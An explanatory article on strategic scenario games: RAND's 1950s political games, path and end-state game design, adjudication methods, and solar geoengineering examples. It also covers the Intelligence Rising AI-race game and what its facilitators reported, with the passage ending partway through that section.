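# Strategic scenario games about long-run governance: how they work and what their outcomes show

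## What is a strategic scenario game?

A strategic scenario game is an exercise in which people play parties with conflicting interests, usually governments, companies or international bodies, and decide move by move how an imagined future unfolds. Armed forces, universities and research institutes use these games mostly to think about war and diplomacy, often over days or weeks of simulated time. Fewer games cover years or decades. Their purpose is to explore which arrangements for governing the world could last, or which decisions would lead to them.

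In April 1956 the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked largely for the US Air Force, spent a month on one such game. Three people played the United States, three the Soviet Union and three Western Europe. Most came from RAND's staff, and the State Department sent three senior diplomats, one of whom sat with the referees. Each team wrote down and dated its government's decisions, then handed them in. The referees judged whether that government could plausibly act that way, and then whether to tell the other teams everything, a fragment or something false. A separate "Committee on Nature" supplied events that no government controls, such as famines, riots and the deaths of important people. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs these procedures from RAND's archive. Bloomfield reported in *Political Gaming* (1959) that, during this game,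 some Soviet contingents left Germany and the NATO allies quarrelled over using force against Nasser's Egypt. Both developments soon appeared in the newspapers as well.

One person or a team plays each actor in such a game, called a **party**. The organisers form the **control team**, which writes the opening situation, supplies information and events, and decides what follows from the players' actions. A **move** is one round of decisions and stands for a stated span of simulated time, which the designer chooses. Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), remarked that an hour of play can easily stand for a week or a month. In long-range games, a single move can cover several years.

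A **run** is one complete play of a game, from start to finish. Two RAND researchers wrote rules for the social scientists' game under which a run ended when the players agreed to stop or, failing that, when the referee called a stop. The rules named no winner, and a run could end with nothing settled. Bloomfield thought that victory meant little in politics and that the value of these games lay in appraising complicated and often unresolved situations.

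**Adjudication** is the procedure that turns actions into outcomes. The referees of 1956 used their own judgement. A rival RAND game used fixed rules, under which the target of one category of hydrogen-bomb attack lost 50 per cent of its capital and 30 per cent of both its population and its forces. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game in which laboratories assign "talent" to research projects and roll one die per unit of talent to see whether the research succeeds. A designer can also let a computer model determine the outcome.

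Play may be closed or open. In **closed play**, the teams meet separately and the control team regulates every message between them. The magazine Nautilus describes a closed Pentagon game from spring 1964 in which senior officials, including the director of Central Intelligence, sat in separate rooms as a red and a blue team, sent orders to a neutral command centre and received mock intelligence reports. In **open play**, the teams talk to each other directly. Finn and Rosenbaum (1988), in *Development of Path Gaming Methodology*, concede that open play is less realistic, but they accept this because their games are for long-range planning and they do not expect such a game to model the world.

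### Methods that people confuse with it

Game theory is a mathematical model of choice and doesn't require anyone to play a game. The analyst lists the parties, their options, and a number for how much each party values every combination of choices, then works out what rational parties would do. A common solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party could do better by changing its own choice alone. In a free-form scenario game, nobody fixes the options and values in advance. The players think up options as they go and may change their minds about what they want. *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities* (Iklé and Leites, 1961) found game theory of only limited use for political negotiation. The title suggests a reason: if bargaining changes what the parties value, numbers fixed beforehand will be wrong by the end. Similarly, according to Bloomfield, RAND's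 gamers gave up quite early on assigning numerical values to political and economic factors because the numbers oversimplified the world.

A computer simulation replaces the players with equations or programmed rules. A researcher can therefore change one input, hold the others constant and rerun it thousands of times, which is hard to do with human players. Some games combine human players with programmed rules. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, set out the complaints that free-form games cannot be replicated and that rigid games leave no room for alternatives their designers did not include. They proposed a game between one person and a computer as a middle way. Many scenario games use computers without being simulations. In most of the formats that Finn and Rosenbaum describe, the computer displays the briefing and keeps the record.

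Expert surveys are more closely related to strategic scenario games. The best known is the Delphi technique, in which specialists give forecasts by questionnaire over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Like political gaming, it came out of RAND, but Dayé's history of forecasting there treats the two as distinct techniques. The specialist on France in the RAND game had to act for the French government, rather than predict on a questionnaire what it would probably do, and the American players found the instability of French commitments maddening.

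A written scenario describes a possible future in prose, and most games start from one. Bloomfield's games often opened with invented press dispatches, beginning two days before the crisis. In a scenario without players, one author or committee decides what every party does, so no party can do anything the writers have not thought of. Scenario planning, which tests present choices against several different futures, can use written scenarios alone or draw on games as well.

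### What the players add, and what they cost

People around a conference table can pool their knowledge, but according to Bloomfield they are not exposed to "the antagonistic will of another", someone who works from different assumptions and has no wish to help them.

The RAND games give some idea of what he meant. In one, the Soviet team decided to keep modernising its forces while avoiding any sensationally aggressive move, which proved awkward for the West. The European players would not commit to heavy military spending until somebody convinced them that the weapons and tactics made sense, and the Western teams were soon questioning the whole concept for a war in Europe. The allies then had to bargain, and their discussions produced an analysis of the conditions under which the United States could offer to share nuclear weapons and the Europeans could accept. RAND's people judged this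 analysis one of the most useful results of the game. An analyst working alone might have reached the same conclusions, but he would have had to think of the difficulties himself.

Players can also surprise the people running the game. In 1958 some MIT students anticipated a rebellion by French settlers and soldiers in Algeria. The umpires doubted it was plausible, but it later happened.

Strategic scenario games take a lot of labour. RAND's 1956 game occupied thirteen people nearly full time for a month, or about a year of one person's work, for a single run. Finn and Rosenbaum offer shorter formats, down to four hours with 12 to 18 players, but a game that short leaves little room for anyone who has not played before. Perla and Markowitz (2009) report in *Conversations with Wargamers* that the US Naval War College once needed a hundred or more controllers and facilitators for its Global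 War Game, and that by 2009 it was looking for a way to manage with far fewer.

A less visible problem is that players bring their own outlook to their roles. Bloomfield worried that Americans would not react as the foreigners they were playing would, however dramatic the performance, and he considered putting foreign nationals on their own countries' teams as a partial remedy.

### From RAND to artificial intelligence

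The political game began outside the United States. Bloomfield credits Germany, where the Wehrmacht Academy held yearly games with officers, politicians and businessmen in the 1930s, and Japan, where an Institute for Total War Research played through an attack on the United States in the summer of 1941. Modern political games, however, descend from those at RAND, which grew out of a disagreement there.

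RAND's mathematicians built their game first. Its players jointly managed nineteen countries with simplified five-commodity economies, under formal rules for trade, alliances, subversion and war. Olaf Helmer, one of its designers, wanted expert judgement to be built into the model beforehand rather than used during play, when the human participant would act as "something like an analogue computer". RAND's social scientists found this ridiculous. Four of them, including Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, designed a replacement with area specialists as players and no prescribed list of moves. Their division played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Goldhamer and Speier's *Some Observations on Political Gaming* appeared in 1959, by which time the division had spent five years on the procedure.

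In an early run of the mathematicians' game, the superpowers began by attacking each other with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing a synthetic Middle East, then occupied both. The last run also ended in atomic war. In the social scientists' game, nobody used nuclear weapons, and players who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to choose. Emery attributes the difference to the realism of the social scientists' game, which he thinks made players feel the weight of their decisions.

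He may be right, but the comparison cannot establish that, because the players, the rules, the secrecy and the freedom to invent moves all differed. In the social scientists' version, a referee might also have rejected an opening nuclear strike as out of character for the government concerned, so some of the restraint could have come from the referee. The comparison does show that two groups at one institute played much the same subject and reached opposite endings, and an ending can depend as much on how the game is built as on anything in the world.

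The free-form version is the one that spread. RAND staff took it to MIT, where in 1958 Bloomfield ran a three-day game about a coup in Poland, with ten teams of scholars and officials. Columbia and West Point tried the technique, and the State Department looked into using it to train diplomats. According to RAND Europe, a new format called "The Day After..." helped revive interest in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Designers have since applied the method to climate policy, food supply and the development of AI, which is the subject of a game by Avin and colleagues.

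### Three purposes

Organisers run these games to teach the players, to generate ideas, or to produce evidence about how the real parties would behave. They often hope to do all three in a single game. Each purpose has to be judged by its own criteria, because a game can achieve one and fail at another.

Games used for teaching work if players come away understanding something better, and by most accounts they do. One graduate student, a staunch Democrat who had played the United States at MIT, exclaimed afterwards: "For the first time in my life I sympathize with John Foster Dulles." But a vivid experience can still mislead. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) concluded that players mostly became more aware of things they already knew. A game may well reinforce players' mistaken beliefs in the same way.

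One run can be enough to generate ideas. Someone has to notice an option, a danger or a question that nobody had raised, and it hardly matters whether the events that prompted it were likely. Generating ideas was Goldhamer's original aim. In 1954 he wanted slow play with a lot of argument, and he said he was not building a device for testing strategies. Five years later, however, Goldhamer and Speier listed testing strategies before they are tried in reality as one of the benefits, along with education and finding problems for research.

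Using a game as evidence requires much more. Anyone who wants to infer from a game how governments would act has to know whether other players would have done the same, and how much the control team affected the result. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) wanted a game for research, so they needed a system for recording the play and a design that let them change key variables and run it again. They noted that neither requirement was typical of a traditional political-military game. Harold Guetzkow at Northwestern University went further and removed real countries altogether, so that his results would depend less on the players' notions of how particular nations behave, but this also made his games less like any actual government.

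Barringer and Whaley surveyed 148 MIT players from nine games. The 82 who responded rated gaming against other techniques on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Use | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Teaching and training (overall) | 4.2 |
| Policy planning (overall) | 3.8 |
| Research (overall) | 3.7 |
| Discovering unanticipated policy alternatives | 4.2 |
| Generating hypotheses about crisis management | 4.0 |
| Testing hypotheses about crisis management | 3.8 |
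| Determining other actors' probable reactions | 3.4 |

The uses rank in the order one would expect, with prediction near the bottom, but the gaps are small and the ratings are opinions. The centre that ran the games also ran the survey, and most professional groups gave their highest ratings to the use closest to their own work. It is more telling that 38 of 74 players, when asked what had been unrealistic, named the control team's handling of the game, the most common answer. Players may still learn something or come up with a new idea in such a game, but the problem is serious for anyone who wants to treat the outcome as a finding.

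Avin and colleagues built the AI game both to train people and to explore possible futures, two purposes that are easily confused. By 2020 they had run more than 30 events. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a population kept mostly content by a universal basic income, and reports of an artificial general intelligence whose safety nobody could agree on. The players may have learned a good deal, but the unemployment figure is weak evidence about the future, because the facilitator decided how technology advanced and what the players' actions led to. Avin and colleagues admit that patterns are hard to find across games with so much freedom, and they went on to build a more constrained version with eight fixed roles.

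## How are end-state and pathway games built?

By 1987 American military planners were sorting some of their games by the span of time they covered. In a *state game* ("state" meaning a condition, not a country), the players examine a set of issues at one moment and take the existing forces and strategies as given. In a *path game*, the players make a series of decisions over ten years or more, and their decisions about what to build change the forces. Tritten and Masterson (1987) set out the distinction in *New Concepts in Global Wargaming*, for the Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment.

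State games can be about the present, but an **end-state game** is one that opens inside a future arrangement, such as a treaty that has been in force for twenty years. The designer describes the arrangement in the briefing, and the players show whether they would keep to it. **Pathway game** is a newer name for a path game.

Designers can combine state and path games. Tritten and Masterson suggested playing a state game first, so that players understand the current problem before they make decisions about the next decade. They also allowed for a war during or at the end of a path game, which players would fight with the forces their earlier decisions had produced.

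Few later designers use either name, and the labels they do use are a poor guide to which kind of game they ran. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban (2023), in *Utopia or Oblivion?*, reserve "tabletop exercise" for events in which players discuss decisions without seeing the consequences, which they do not count as games. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, applies both "tabletop exercise" and "simulation game" to the same event. The dates in the scenario and what the players were free to change are a safer guide.

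### How a path game runs

Finn and Rosenbaum wrote the fullest description of the method in 1988 for the Defense Nuclear Agency. The agency had sponsored the first path game in May 1984 at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. It wanted to know whether a game could reveal the consequences that decisions about buying strategic weapons would have ten to twenty years later. The players made purchases for 1984, then 1985 to 1990, then 1990 to 1995.

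Finn and Rosenbaum define a "path" as a set of decisions connecting the present to a preferred future. The main technique for studying one is to compress time, so that players see the consequences of a decision the same day. In the real world, someone who cancels a weapon may wait eight years to find out whether it mattered, and has usually left the job by then.

The early games jumped five or ten years at a time, and players often carried on as if the date had not changed. Finn and Rosenbaum therefore advise that a move should cover one or two years, or even less, although their glossary allows up to five. Three two-year moves cover only six years, so covering decades requires more moves, several linked games or longer moves. The contractors who developed the later games partly solved this problem by first working through the whole period themselves in small steps to find out which variables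 mattered most, which allowed players to make longer moves.

Before inviting anybody, the designers draw a "path diagram", a flow chart of the main decisions and the likely options at each. Finn and Rosenbaum's example is the modernisation of NATO's conventional forces. Their diagram begins with whether the United States and the Soviet Union sign a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. If they do, a treaty on conventional arms becomes possible. If they don't, the allies have to choose between raising, holding and cutting their defence budgets. The players decide these matters, but the control team decides others, such as what sort of president the Americans elect in 1988. The diagram is meant as a rough guide, and players are encouraged to add options.

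The blue team represents the organisation that sponsors the game, or the main decision-maker. The red team represents its chief competitor, and the green team represents everyone else who matters. In a NATO game, green could include Congress, the European allies and public opinion on both sides of the Atlantic. Grouping them this way takes fewer people and rooms, but it puts parties that disagree under one team leader. A path game can even run with only a blue team and a control team, because the object is to explore decisions and nobody has to win.

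At the start of each move, the control team gives the players their **charge**, a list of questions they must answer before the move ends. One question might be under what conditions the NATO allies would agree to spend more on defence. The players answer by choosing among the options or inventing their own. The control team then writes a new situation based on their answers and issues the next charge. Without a charge, a discussion among a dozen experts wanders. But whoever writes the charge decides what the players spend their time on, and a danger that isn't in any charge may never come up.

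The last move is usually a replay of the first. For example, the blue team might reject the nuclear treaty in move one, then discover in move two that neither Congress nor the allies will pay for more conventional forces without a treaty. When the players return to move one, they may decide that the treaty is better than they thought. Finn and Rosenbaum value the replay because it makes players connect near-term decisions with long-range goals. It is probably the most distinctive part of the method.

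The game normally ends with the replay, so nobody plays out the consequences of the revised decision. The blue team learns that one choice went badly in one game, but can still only make a better-informed guess about whether the alternative would have gone better.

One game on military competition between the superpowers addressed part of this problem by using two blue teams and two red teams. The first blue team played a conservative administration, and its decisions set the starting point for both blue teams in move two, so that a single game could follow more than one path.

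### Four formats

Finn and Rosenbaum describe four versions of the path game. The team numbers below include the control team.

| | Mini-game | One-day game | Multi-day game | Extended game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total length | 4 hours | 1 day | 3–4 days | More than 1 month |
| Length of a move | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Break between moves | None | 1 hour | 1 day | More than 1 week |
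| Moves | 2, plus a replay | 3, or 2 plus a replay | 3, sometimes with a replay | 3 |
| Teams | 2 | 3–4 | 4 | 3 |
| Players | 12–18 | 40–50 | 40–50 | 30–40 |
| Best suited to | Finding neglected issues | Educating many people | Educating many people about a very complex problem | Working out policy recommendations |

An extended game with three four-hour moves has twelve hours of play, no more than a multi-day game. The extra weeks allow for analysis between moves, when the control team can work out how the players' decisions would affect a budget or a production line, and the players can consult their colleagues. Finn and Rosenbaum admit that in practice both groups frequently failed to do this work, and the format has little to recommend it when that happens.

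The mini-game, by contrast, leaves too little time. Fifteen people sharing a one-hour move get four minutes each, so they can't do calculations and must keep to broad strategy. But a mini-game is easy enough to repeat. The contractors played seven among themselves to prepare for one game on missile defence with the client's staff. They came to recommend playing each subject three times, first among the designers, then with staff officials, and finally with senior people, whose time is scarce. By 1987, most of the path games that Finn and Rosenbaum list were mini-games.

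None of the formats can easily cover several decades. A one-day game with three moves of five years each covers fifteen years, which is already at the limit of what Finn and Rosenbaum think players can absorb.

### What the designer has to decide

The designer first chooses the question, which determines whether the game needs an end state or a pathway. CSIS's *Power and Planet* describes a one-day game from July 2024 in which a bloc of developed countries establishes a climate club. The question was whether the club's expansion would lead to wider cooperation on emissions or set off trade wars. Players can explore this from inside the club's first years, but they can't explore how such a club would form, because the game starts with it already established. Tritten and Masterson advise starting a game at the point where the issues become important, which may even be after a ceasefire.

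Designers next choose the **parties**. This choice matters greatly in a game about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting a small fraction of sunlight back into space. Dove, Horton and Ricke (2021), who took part in a governance exercise on the subject, note that it might substantially reduce climate risks while creating ecological and political ones. It appears to be cheap and technically simple. According to Resources for the Future's *Addressing Social Science Questions about Solar Radiation Modification* (2025), a relatively small number of countries could act unilaterally. A designer might therefore give the main roles to those few countries or to the many that would have to live with the result.

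A summer school in Banff, Canada, tried several sets of roles in 2019. *A Scenario of Solar Geoengineering Governance* (Schenuit, Gilligan and Viswamohanan, 2021) describes a scenario set in 2040. Nine countries vulnerable to climate change, among them India, Egypt and Mexico, reveal that they have secretly run a small solar geoengineering programme for three years. They will expand it in two years unless the world agrees on a plan. The players acted as expert advisers to the great powers, which had to respond, and nobody played the nine. The exercise could therefore show much more about how advisers to strong countries might react than about how the nine would bargain. *Reflections on a hypothetical decentralized grassroots deployment solar geoengineering scenario* (Pasek, Morrow and colleagues) considers a case in which the people doing the cooling are not governments, so the usual diplomatic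 roles would be the wrong ones. The choice of parties also limits which alliances can form.

**Resources** are what each party can spend or threaten with, such as money, aircraft, votes, troops and the right to act. In the game that Gartenstein-Ross and Urban describe, which ran online in spring 2021, each of six teams, including Mexico, the US intelligence community and Google, could take three actions and conclude two negotiations per turn. This allowance kept the referees' workload manageable, but it also let a company act as often as a superpower. By the end, Google had joined with Puerto Rico to found a new state. The equal allowance may have contributed to that, though the plot also had many invented microstates.

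A designer must also decide what **information** each party gets. The same 2021 game had a public news feed and longer press articles that everyone could read, private intelligence memos for single teams, and briefings from people acting as diplomats or analysts. What the briefing leaves out can matter as much, because players fill the gaps themselves. At Banff, two groups totaling 16 people received the same scenario about the nine countries. One group assumed that the great powers cared most about keeping their position. It advised them to appeal publicly to good governance while secretly offering India a permanent seat on the UN Security Council if it deserted its partners. The other group assumed that Cold War alignments no longer applied, and proposed a temporary joint body, open to other interested countries, that would spend up to four years seeking agreement.

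Schenuit and colleagues attribute the difference largely to what the groups believed about geopolitics in 2040. With only two groups, it could also have come from a few forceful individuals. Either way, designers need to specify the balance of power in the briefing if they want to compare runs, but should leave it out if they want to expose people's assumptions.

The **length of moves** determines how closely consequences follow from decisions, because a longer jump in time leaves more for someone other than the players to invent. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban's players took three turns in 2026 and then jumped to 2036 for the last two, so that they would face the consequences of their earlier decisions. The designers drew on forecasts for the 2026 plot, but for 2036 they used techniques for imagining alternative futures. The 2036 world therefore reflected both the players' decisions and the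 designers' imagination, and players could not easily tell which was responsible for what.

### Adjudicating an action

Suppose that in some future year India secretly exceeds an agreed limit on its cooling flights. A designer can use free judgement, fixed rules or a matrix game to decide whether the other parties find out.

Under **free judgement**, the control team decides the results of the teams' actions. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban's teams could propose almost anything, but they could not dictate the result. If a team ordered an airstrike on a compound, for example, the referees decided whether it killed the terrorist leader inside. This method copes well with actions that nobody foresaw. Finn and Rosenbaum think that no other approach is feasible for path games, because too many actors and issues come into play over decades.

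The drawback is that the referees' beliefs affect the outcome, as they did in the AI game that ended in 2035. In the online game's version of 2036, geoengineering had largely dealt with climate change, and Jordan, which had been close to collapse, was a regional leader in managing it. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban credit the teams' efforts, but the organisers decided whether the technology worked. Still, the players faced a situation few of them would have planned for, in which some environmentalists were angry that the problem had been solved.

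With **fixed rules**, the designer decides beforehand how outcomes will be determined. A rule might give every secret flight programme a one-in-two chance of discovery each year. India's chance of keeping its programme hidden for three years is then ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, in every run. Anyone can inspect the rule and argue with it. But players may work out which actions the model rewards and stop asking what their government would do, which Tritten and Masterson call "gaming the game". They recommend leaving the model to the control team, which translates the players' orders into inputs and reports the results in ordinary language.

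A rule can also score whole policies. Finn and Rosenbaum describe a computer program that gives each option marks from 0 to 100 on several criteria and combines them in a weighted average:

Score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here each *s* is a mark and each *w* is the importance of that criterion. Suppose weapon A gets 90 for military capability and 30 for the allies' reaction, while weapon B gets 50 and 80. If capability counts double, A scores 70 and B scores 60. If the allies' reaction counts double, A scores 50 and B scores 70. Changing only the weights reverses the ranking. In path games, somebody has to set the weights before play begins because there is no time during the game, so the score on the screen partly reflects what that person thought important.

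In a **matrix game**, players argue for their actions. A player states what their party does, what effect it should have, and why it should succeed. The other players give reasons why it should fail. The facilitator weighs the arguments to set the odds, and the player rolls dice. In one common version, the player needs 7 or more on two dice, with one added for each strong argument in favor and one subtracted for each strong argument against.

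India's player might argue that the extra flights could be hidden among the permitted ones and that India controls its own airfields. An opponent might reply that satellites can measure the particles. If the facilitator accepts all three arguments, India has a net advantage of one, and its player needs to roll 6 or more on two dice to keep the flights secret. The probability of that is 72 per cent (26 of the 36 possible rolls). It would be 58 per cent (21 of 36) if the arguments were evenly balanced and 42 per cent (15 of 36) if India had a net disadvantage of one.

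This brings the players' knowledge into the adjudication and leaves a record of their reasons, which may be worth more afterwards than the result. It also favours people who argue well. The dice make it harder to draw conclusions from a single run, because at 72 per cent, India would be caught in more than a quarter of runs even if every player did and said the same things. Free judgement is no more repeatable, since another referee might have ruled the other way. With either method, it would help to show players a range of possible outcomes, as Tritten and Masterson prefer.

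At Banff, participants adjudicated each other's proposals. Each group handed its proposal to the other group working on the same scenario, which wrote a "stress test" of things that might go wrong once the proposal was in force, such as extreme weather or hostile reactions from other countries. The first group then revised its plan. Rivals are likely to find weaknesses that a polite referee would pass over, but they have no reason to pick the most probable problems. The organisers wrote in Legal Planet's *What if someone just does it?* (2021) that scenario methods do not confidently prove anything and can only suggest which courses of action look more or less promising.

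The designer's last choice is the **stopping rule**. Finn and Rosenbaum's formats end after a set number of moves. A game can also end when a certain event occurs, such as players signing a treaty or a member leaving. A fixed length is easier to organise, but the game may end before anything is settled. If players know which move is last, they can also break an agreement on that move without facing retaliation, so a designer studying whether agreements hold should keep the number of moves secret.

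### An end-state game in 2070

Imagine that a research institute wants to study whether an international body could govern solar geoengineering. Everything that follows is invented, including the numbers.

The year is 2070, and a body called the Authority has been operating for some time. It sets the amount of cooling, licenses the aircraft that spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, and publishes measurements. There are five parties, and three of the five votes are enough to change the Authority's target of 0.6 °C of cooling.

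| Party | Cooling it wants | Cooling it supplies | Additional cooling it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| United States | 0.5 °C | 0.3 °C | 0 °C |
| China | 0.6 °C | 0.2 °C | 0 °C |
| Pacific island states | 1.0 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| India | 1.2 °C | 0.1 °C | 0.6 °C |

Part of the problem can be solved by hand. If each party votes for whichever target is closer to the one it wants, no majority will change the present target. Only India and the islands would vote to raise it, and only Russia and the United States would vote to lower it. China, whose preference is in the middle, is content with it.

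India has enough idle aircraft to add 0.6 °C of cooling by itself, which would bring the total to the 1.2 °C it wants, and in this game nobody else can remove the particles. Schenuit and colleagues call this the "free driver" problem: a few parties can change everybody's climate without anyone else's help or consent. Whether India will do so depends on how it expects the others to respond and how much it values being a member in good standing. The table includes neither factor, which is a reason to use players.

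The game has three moves of four months each. Nobody can build new aircraft that quickly, so resources stay fixed, as they should in a state game. In the first move, a heatwave kills a large number of people in India, and India must decide whether to ask the Authority for more cooling, launch its idle aircraft, or wait. In the second, Russia blames a failed harvest on the programme and demands compensation. In the third, the United States must decide whether to keep paying for half of the cooling. If the programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return quickly (termination shock), so an American threat to leave would alarm everyone except perhaps Russia.

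Somebody must also play the Authority. If the control team does it, the Authority will be neutral and competent, because the control team has no interests of its own in the game. A separate team might defend its budget or avoid offending the Americans, as real officials sometimes do. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban gave the United Nations Secretariat its own team. A separate team is the better choice for testing whether an institution lasts, though it takes more players.

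Before play begins, the designers write down that the arrangement holds if all five parties are still members at the end and the cooling has stayed within 0.1 °C of the target. They can then rerun the game with one change, such as requiring four votes or making the flight records public. Tritten and Masterson recommend the same procedure for war games, with wars that are identical except for one key variable.

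Designers can use a game like this to find weak points in the arrangement. For example, if India launches its aircraft in several runs because the Authority has no quick procedure for emergencies, the designers have found a defect in the charter. They can then add an emergency clause and see whether India's players behave differently.

An end-state game cannot show how the world would reach such an Authority, or whether it ever would, because the designers start with the Authority already in place. They also have to choose, perhaps without noticing, how it came about. An Authority that the great powers imposed after a crisis would have different enemies in 2070 from one that grew out of forty years of joint research, even if their charters were identical. If the briefing doesn't mention the history, the players will invent their own, as the two groups at Banff did.

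Most real exercises on the subject have been closer to this version. IAI's *From the laboratory to scientific diplomacy* describes a simulation held in Bogotá in October 2025 for officials and researchers from Latin America and the Caribbean. They began with a regional consultation on their priorities and red lines, then held a mock plenary session on a fictitious draft resolution. The Degrees Initiative's *Researchers and policymakers team up in Bogotá* explains that the simulation was held because decisions about this technology need informed participation from every region. A two-day negotiation over one text serves that purpose well, but it can't show what the parties would do with the resolution ten years later.

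### A pathway game from 2030 to 2070

In the pathway version, the same five parties start in 2030, and there is no Authority. Players make moves in 2030, 2045 and 2070, then replay 2030.

The opening briefing has to describe the rules that already exist. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, trace the history of the field's governance from 2006 to 2024 and argue that, contrary to a common assumption, the field is far from ungoverned. For the path diagram, the designers can work backward from the goal, a technique used in the later path games. A functioning Authority in 2070 needs aircraft, measurements that all sides trust, and a charter that the main powers have accepted. Each becomes a decision that the players must face on the way.

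In 2030, each party's charge is to decide whether to seek a ban, join an international research programme, or develop the technology alone. In 2045, the parties decide whether to share control of whatever exists by then, keep it national, or shut it down. The charge for 2070 can't be written in advance because it depends on what the players have built.

The steps of 15 and 25 years are far longer than Finn and Rosenbaum recommend. If the game followed their advice and used two-year moves, it would need twenty moves to get from 2030 to 2070, which would take twenty hours even at the pace of a mini-game. The institute could reasonably keep its three dates if the designers first work through the intervals themselves. They should also tell players which developments followed from the players' decisions and which the control team added.

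Another difficulty is that such long steps span many changes of government. Ten American presidential elections fall between 2030 and 2070, but the same person may play the United States throughout, remembering every promise and insult. Finn and Rosenbaum want as few changes of player as possible, because newcomers disrupt the game. But real governments change their players all the time, and long-run governance requires promises that outlive the people who made them. The institute could replace some players in 2045 and accept the disruption. If it does not, its agreements will probably look more durable than they should.

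In one imaginary run, the United States and China each choose to develop the technology alone in 2030. India proposes joint measurements and gets no answer. By 2045 the two national programmes have incompatible data, and the parties spend the whole move accusing each other of causing droughts. In 2070 three countries are flying aircraft under a loose agreement that any of them can leave, and no Authority exists. When the players return to 2030, the United States and China accept India's proposal.

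The institute learns from this which decision the players came to regret and what they think ruled out the alternatives. Early agreement on measurements is still only a hypothesis, but it is now one worth testing, and perhaps one that nobody had proposed before. If the players have three options in 2030 and three in 2045, and the control team chooses between mild and severe warming in each interval, there are 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 routes to 2070. The run followed one of them, and the replay took only the first step of another. To find out whether joint measurements would have helped, the players would have to continue from the new 2030 with the same warming as before.

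The pathway game also cannot show whether an Authority would last. The players in this run did not found one. If they had done so in 2045, they would have had only one move, in 2070, in which to keep or break its rules, and the control team would have decided how well it had worked in the 25 years between.

The institute could follow Tritten and Masterson and combine the two versions, playing from 2030 to 2070 and then starting an end-state game in the resulting world. The players would know their institution's history from having played it, so nobody would have to invent a backstory. But each group would reach 2070 with a different institution, or with none, so the institute could no longer compare the runs as tests of one charter.

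## What have games about long-run governance found?

Organisers of long-range games rarely publish enough about their runs for an outsider to judge the results. The fullest account is of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the race to build advanced AI, which three facilitators ran 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. RAND has reported on a series of short exercises about AI crises. Two games on other subjects, *Utopia or Oblivion?* and *Food Chain Reaction*, each simulate about a decade.

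### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising grew out of the free-form AI game that Avin and colleagues described in 2020. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the later version, a pathway game with many more rules.

Four teams usually play: the American and Chinese governments, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. In each move, which covers two years, a team divides its research capacity among AI projects and can take two policy actions of its own invention. Teams commit to their choices without knowing the others' and can keep their own secret afterwards. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, partly by rolling dice.

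Research in the game follows a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries depend on which others. The top level is *radically transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change human life as much as farming or the steam engine did. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, both to jolt the players and so that world politics would still look familiar when the top level arrived. By 2024 they found, to their chagrin, that the game's pace had been closer to reality than their own expectations. They deserve some credit for that, but the game's accuracy on this point isn't evidence of how governments or companies behave, because the designers set the pace before anyone played.

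Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Teams win by meeting their own victory conditions, but under some conditions everyone loses. If a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll typically decides whether the system is safe. When several teams deploy at once, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system makes the ending a bad one.

If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance of a good ending is 80 per cent with one system, 64 with two and 51 with three. Under these rules, a race that ends in a tie is more dangerous than one with a clear winner, even if nobody skimps on safety.

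### Who played, and where the findings come from

Five of the 43 games were held at effective altruism conferences and had 20 to 60 players each. Many people in that community already worry about AI. The other 38 games were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people. Most of these groups were university courses, student groups, training programmes, think tanks and charities. Four games were for AI companies and two for insurers. The list of client types does not include government departments, though three games are listed under "other".

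The players knew more about AI than the general public. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. This background equipped them to invent plausible moves for an AI company, but it is less clear that they knew how a Chinese or American leader would respond to those moves.

The team encouraged its facilitators to fill in a form after each game, with an account of the main events and rankings for eleven themes such as espionage and military threats. They did so for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

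The published findings come from a later exercise with the three facilitators, Avin, Gruetzemacher and James Fox. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from the games they had run. Each then listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed the facilitator's views. Saeri led a session in which the three grouped their notes and agreed on a label for each group.

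This is a reasonable way to collect what experienced people have noticed, but it produces shared recollections rather than counts. The paper relies on phrases like "often", "quite a few" and "a large minority", and gives no count of how many games ended in war, a lasting treaty or a safe system. For more than half of the games, the facilitators had no form to consult. People looking back over four years are more likely to remember a nuclear exchange in the last ten minutes of a game than a game in which little happened.

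### What happened in the races

When all research was public, the technology companies almost always raced. They poached each other's researchers and put most of their capacity into projects that would increase it further. They also spent a good deal of time persuading both governments that safety mattered, but typically left their own safety research until the end or tried to get a government to pay for it.

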